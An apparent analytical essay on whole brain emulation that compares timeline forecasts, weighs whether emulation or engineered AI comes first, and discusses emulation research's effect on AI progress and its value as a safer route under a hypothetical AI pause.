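| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI built from models of brain regions | Trends in computing power | 2020s to 2030s |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | Human emulation, if electrophysiology is enough | Trends in hardware | Before mid-century |
| Sandberg, 2014 | One-to-one working model of a human brain | 100,000 random scenarios | 50% by 2064, if it ever arrives |
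| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the original | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | 10% by 2075, 50% by 2125, 90% by 2200 |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human emulation, without one person's memories | Personal judgement after a year of research and interviews | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Human emulation | News article about the same research project | "A few decades away" |

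### Where the 2064 figure comes from

The estimate of a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064 comes from Sandberg's 2014 model, not from the 2008 roadmap he co-wrote. It assumes that emulation will be achieved eventually. The roadmap's dates are mostly for when computers would be powerful enough.

Sandberg assumed that an emulation would need a fast enough computer, a project that could afford it, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He could not predict any of these with confidence, so he gave each a range and drew random combinations. The computing budget lay between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning would start at some point in the next 30 years and take about 10 years, give or take 10. He gave neuroscience a much wider spread, of 30 years. In each scenario, emulation arrives with the slowest of the three technologies:

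T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Among the successful scenarios, 2.4% produced an emulation before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. In the remaining 20% of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

An earlier version of the model, which used different data on computer prices, gave a median of 2059 for the scenarios in which hardware became good enough. It never did in 51% of scenarios, so the overall chance by 2059 was about 25%. Sandberg warned against treating the failure rates as real probabilities and described the model as largely a way of combining his own guesses.

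In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that Sandberg's model had the cost of computing nearly reach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg's revised paper includes an alternative with no floor. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of his main scenarios and scanning in only 8%, but the model had no budget for scanning. Scanning now looks like the larger obstacle, because existing computers can already run human-sized networks, while a scan of one human brain would cost billions of dollars at best.

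Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation requires. Emulation must wait for the slowest of these technologies, so including the missing ones could only make a forecast later. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) identified tiny probes that could collect data throughout a living brain as one of the two greatest uncertainties about emulation by 2063. Sandberg's model has no separate term for such recordings, and nobody is close to making them in a human.

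### Why neuroscientists and emulation researchers disagree

The 2025 survey went to researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and to people with abstracts at a large computational neuroscience conference. About 12% of the first group and 7% of the second responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people probably did not respond because of enthusiasm for emulation.

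Respondents chose from a list of years that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200, so the median answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s. Only about 10% of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. But respondents to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey gave a median probability of 62% that anyone could, even in theory, emulate an animal's long-term memory from a complete map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells, and 40% without recordings from that animal. Respondents may have had a looser kind of emulation in mind when they gave dates, and some commented that the term was ambiguous.

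Schons's date is for an easier target, a generic human brain, and it depends on success with smaller animals first. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million, and a convincing emulation of a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion. The mouse could cost ten times that estimate and take ten years longer. A delay of 20 to 50 years for the human brain would move the date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, which overlaps with the early part of the neuroscientists' range.

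The Allen Institute's estimate of a "few decades" adds little independent support for Schons's forecast, because its article describes the project Schons led and one of the project's authors works at the institute. Schons and the neuroscientists also disagree about small animals, and those forecasts can be checked sooner. The median neuroscientist expected an emulated worm around 2045, while Schons expects a fly or fish between about 2029 and 2034. If there is no validated emulation of a fly or fish by the late 2030s, Schons's date for human emulation will be hard to defend.

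### Emulation first or AI first

Hanson's economy of copied workers depends on emulation arriving before engineered AI can do the same jobs. In *The Age of Em* he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10%. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries in total, which gave Hanson a reason to expect emulation first.

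Bostrom expected brain-inspired AI to come first, because some of the brain's methods would be useful without a complete copy.

Hanson's extrapolation has failed badly. Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scores roughly doubled between the models of 2023 and 2025, and even if their scale overstates progress, it has been much faster than 5% in 20 years. Bostrom was right that AI would get ahead of emulation, but it did so through language models trained on enormous amounts of text, with little help from brain scans. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected emulations, if anyone ever creates them, to come in the distant future or after AGI, though they thought AI could make emulations arrive sooner.

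Forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The same researchers put the full automation of jobs at 2116, only nine years before the neuroscientists' median for a human emulation. The wording of the question greatly affects such dates, and the researchers answered before most of the recent progress.

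Some forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expect AGI much sooner than survey respondents do, within one to four years of early 2026 according to Sarma and colleagues. Even if emulation arrives on Schons's optimistic date, an emulation would be the first machine with human-level general intelligence only if engineered AI fell short of that level until the late 2040s. There is no particular reason to expect AI progress to stall for 20 years just short of the level of a good employee, though it could. This version of the threshold claim, in which emulation comes first, is therefore very probably false.

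### How fast AI could build an emulation

AI might also make emulation possible sooner. Schons expects it to greatly speed up some parts of the work but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work is handling biological tissue, and the speed of the chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, asks how long the job would take if superintelligent AI already existed and could do all the design, programming and proofreading. Its estimates are rough, and its author made many of them with help from Claude. The remaining physical work has three main stages:

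- **Learning the rules by which neurons change, 3 to 12 months.** Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature before an experiment can start.
- **Testing the method on a mouse, 2 to 4 months.** Someone has to scan the mouse's brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real animal's.
- **Scanning a person, 2 to 4 months.** This assumes thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

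The stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. According to the analysis, the work could take about six months with roughly $10 billion of equipment if some stages overlap, simulations replace most of the experiments and everything works the first time, but more than a year is more realistic.

The first stage is the hardest to estimate. To learn a rule, researchers would stimulate a neuron of a known type, wait, then preserve it and measure what had changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Molecular simulations could replace some of them, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as a real one.

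A year looks more like a lower limit than a forecast. The fast microscopes cannot yet produce images at the necessary resolution. An emulated mouse might also behave normally for an hour but go wrong after a month, and checking its behaviour over a year would mean observing real mice for a year. A careful team would also want to emulate a monkey before scanning a human volunteer, because the scan would kill the volunteer.

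Emulation could arrive sooner than estimated if a superintelligence found a better way to scan brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that this is unlikely, because the scanner would have to extract petabytes of detail from all parts of a brain, and no known signal can carry that much out of living tissue without damaging it. This physical constraint is real, but predictions about what a superintelligence could not invent deserve less confidence than the estimates for mouse brains and microscopes.

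If building an emulation within a year requires superintelligence, that emulation is not a threshold on the way to superintelligence. Emulation could still come first if a less capable AI sped up the work without being able to improve itself much. AI would then have to become good enough to work out the brain's learning rules and make little further progress for years afterward.

### What an emulation would add to an economy with AI

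The stronger threshold claim was that emulation would set off rapid growth in intelligence because trained minds could be copied and run quickly. Engineered AI already has both advantages, and its copies cost far less.

An emulation would run on about 20,000 H100 chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needs 100 chips. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. Having an emulated person spend several hours writing the same memo would cost over $100,000 at human speed, or perhaps a fifth of that at the highest plausible speed.

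The comparison overstates AI's advantage if its cheap memo is worse than the emulated person's. But a living expert who charges $200 an hour could spend eight hours correcting the memo for $1,600. An emulation also has to compete with living people as long as they can do what AI does badly.

Hardware would also limit the number of emulations. By one forecast, the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If they did nothing else, those chips could run about 2,000 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the work of 10,000 people. Hanson imagined billions of emulations. Cheaper memory or distillation could raise the number a great deal, but most improvements in chips would also make engineered AI cheaper.

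Emulations would also inherit the brain's inefficiencies. The brain evolved with slow nerve fibres and whatever learning rules chemistry allowed, and much of it controls movement and the body. Engineers who design an AI to do research can leave these things out. An emulation might still have a valuable ability that engineered AI lacked, such as better judgement about which ideas matter. This would cause rapid growth only if AI lacked the ability long enough for thousands of emulated people to make a difference when millions of living researchers already have it.

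A working emulation would still be a sign that hardware or knowledge had become sufficient, but it would probably come too late to warn that superintelligence was near. People watching for superintelligence would learn more from tests of whether AI can do a researcher's job.

### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Emulation research could affect the arrival of superintelligence even if nobody finishes an emulation. The Allen Institute lists AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy among its possible benefits. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, a LessWrong post, treats the same possibility as a reason not to do the research.

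According to the post, a completed emulation might be very good for humanity, because it would be a powerful mind with human values. But researchers would first produce accurate models of some neurons, then some of the rules for learning, then perhaps a working piece of cortex. AI companies, which have more money and more experience in turning ideas into capable systems, could use these parts long before anyone could assemble them into a person. The project might then stall, having sped up AI without producing an emulation.

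The post also considers ways around this. One is a secret project, but it would have to keep its discoveries from leaking for many years. Researchers could also avoid studying how synapses change, but an emulation with frozen synapses would be about as useful as a language model, which already exists. Or they could use machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data, but training a system to be capable is easier than training it to be human in the same way as the original. The more gaps they filled this way, the less reason there would be to trust the result.

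One commenter, who largely agreed about projects that aim at a full emulation, defended mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so small studies have already revealed most of what AI developers could learn about it from a large map. But the parts of the brain that control innate drives, such as loneliness or compassion, contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Laboratories describe about ten a year, so describing them all would take centuries. Researchers could use a complete map to choose which groups to study first, and might learn from it how to give an AI kinder motives without making it more capable.

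The post's author replied that researchers have often made such trades, accepting a small acceleration of AI in return for a large gain in safety, and that the results have been bad. The author added that their funders have not been able to tell good trades from bad ones either. The commenter answered that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal more carefully, not to reject them all.

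*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day on average. That average could include a small chance of a large effect, if the brain's method of learning turned out to be what AI was missing. This is not absurd, since people learn from far less data than language models do. But if engineered AI keeps improving without that knowledge, emulation research will have less and less to speed up, so the argument that it does harm by bringing AGI forward is weaker than it was when AI was less advanced.

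### Emulation as a safer route

The main argument for building emulations anyway is that they may be easier to trust than AI. Copies of people with good judgement might oversee AI or work out how to make it safe, and someone might gradually enhance one of them into a superintelligence that still cared about people. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to limit the dangers of AI, but is now less certain that it would help, because AI is developing so fast.

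An accurate copy would begin with the original person's values, which is an advantage over a system whose values developers have to train and then test. But this advantage depends on the copy's accuracy. A small error in the rules for synapses could affect the emulation like a drug that never wears off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that uploading a trusted person might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

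Even a perfect copy of a person would be in a situation no human has faced. It might be one of hundreds of identical people, owned by a company and able to modify its own mind, so the original person's decency in ordinary life would be limited evidence of how the copy would behave. Enhancing the copy would be even riskier, since making someone much more intelligent is a bigger change than any drug produces.

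The LessWrong analysis adds that researchers can see more of what happens in language models than in people. This objection is weaker, because engineers could also read every variable in an emulation. The main advantage of language models here is that researchers have spent years testing them. The analysis also too quickly dismisses using an emulation as a working example of human values, on the grounds that language models already contain a rich picture of those values. Being able to describe what people care about is different from caring about it.

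In his 2014 book, Bostrom was unsure whether developing emulations before engineered AI would be safer overall. Emulations might make the later arrival of engineered AI less dangerous. But humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one, and a failed attempt at emulation might produce brain-inspired AI that nobody understood well.

With AI so far ahead, the plan now needs AI to wait. If governments agreed to a worldwide pause, emulation could catch up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to calculate what it would be worth to prepare for this. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and earlier research saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly:

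V = h × Δ × e^(−hT)

V is greatest when the pause lasts, on average, as long as the emulations take to build. The analysis estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months (Δ). With T = 12 months, the greatest value of V is about 0.9%, but the analysis uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that politics would then allow a pause, or 1% for both. If having emulations in time reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the $100 million would reduce it by 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1, or three in a million.

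Most of those numbers are guesses, and someone could reasonably think a pause five times as likely, which would make the result five times as high. The 12-month figure is a more serious weakness because it depends on help from extremely capable AI, which a pause might forbid. Without that help, building an emulation would take decades. A pause with an average length of five years has an 82% chance of lasting at least one year but only about a 2% chance of lasting at least 20.

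The plan therefore works best if governments pause AI development after AI can solve the main problems of emulation but before it becomes dangerous. They would also have to decide whether to restrict neuroscience. If partial knowledge of the brain can produce powerful AI, developers could use brain research to get around the pause, but restricting that research would delay the emulations the pause is meant to allow time for.
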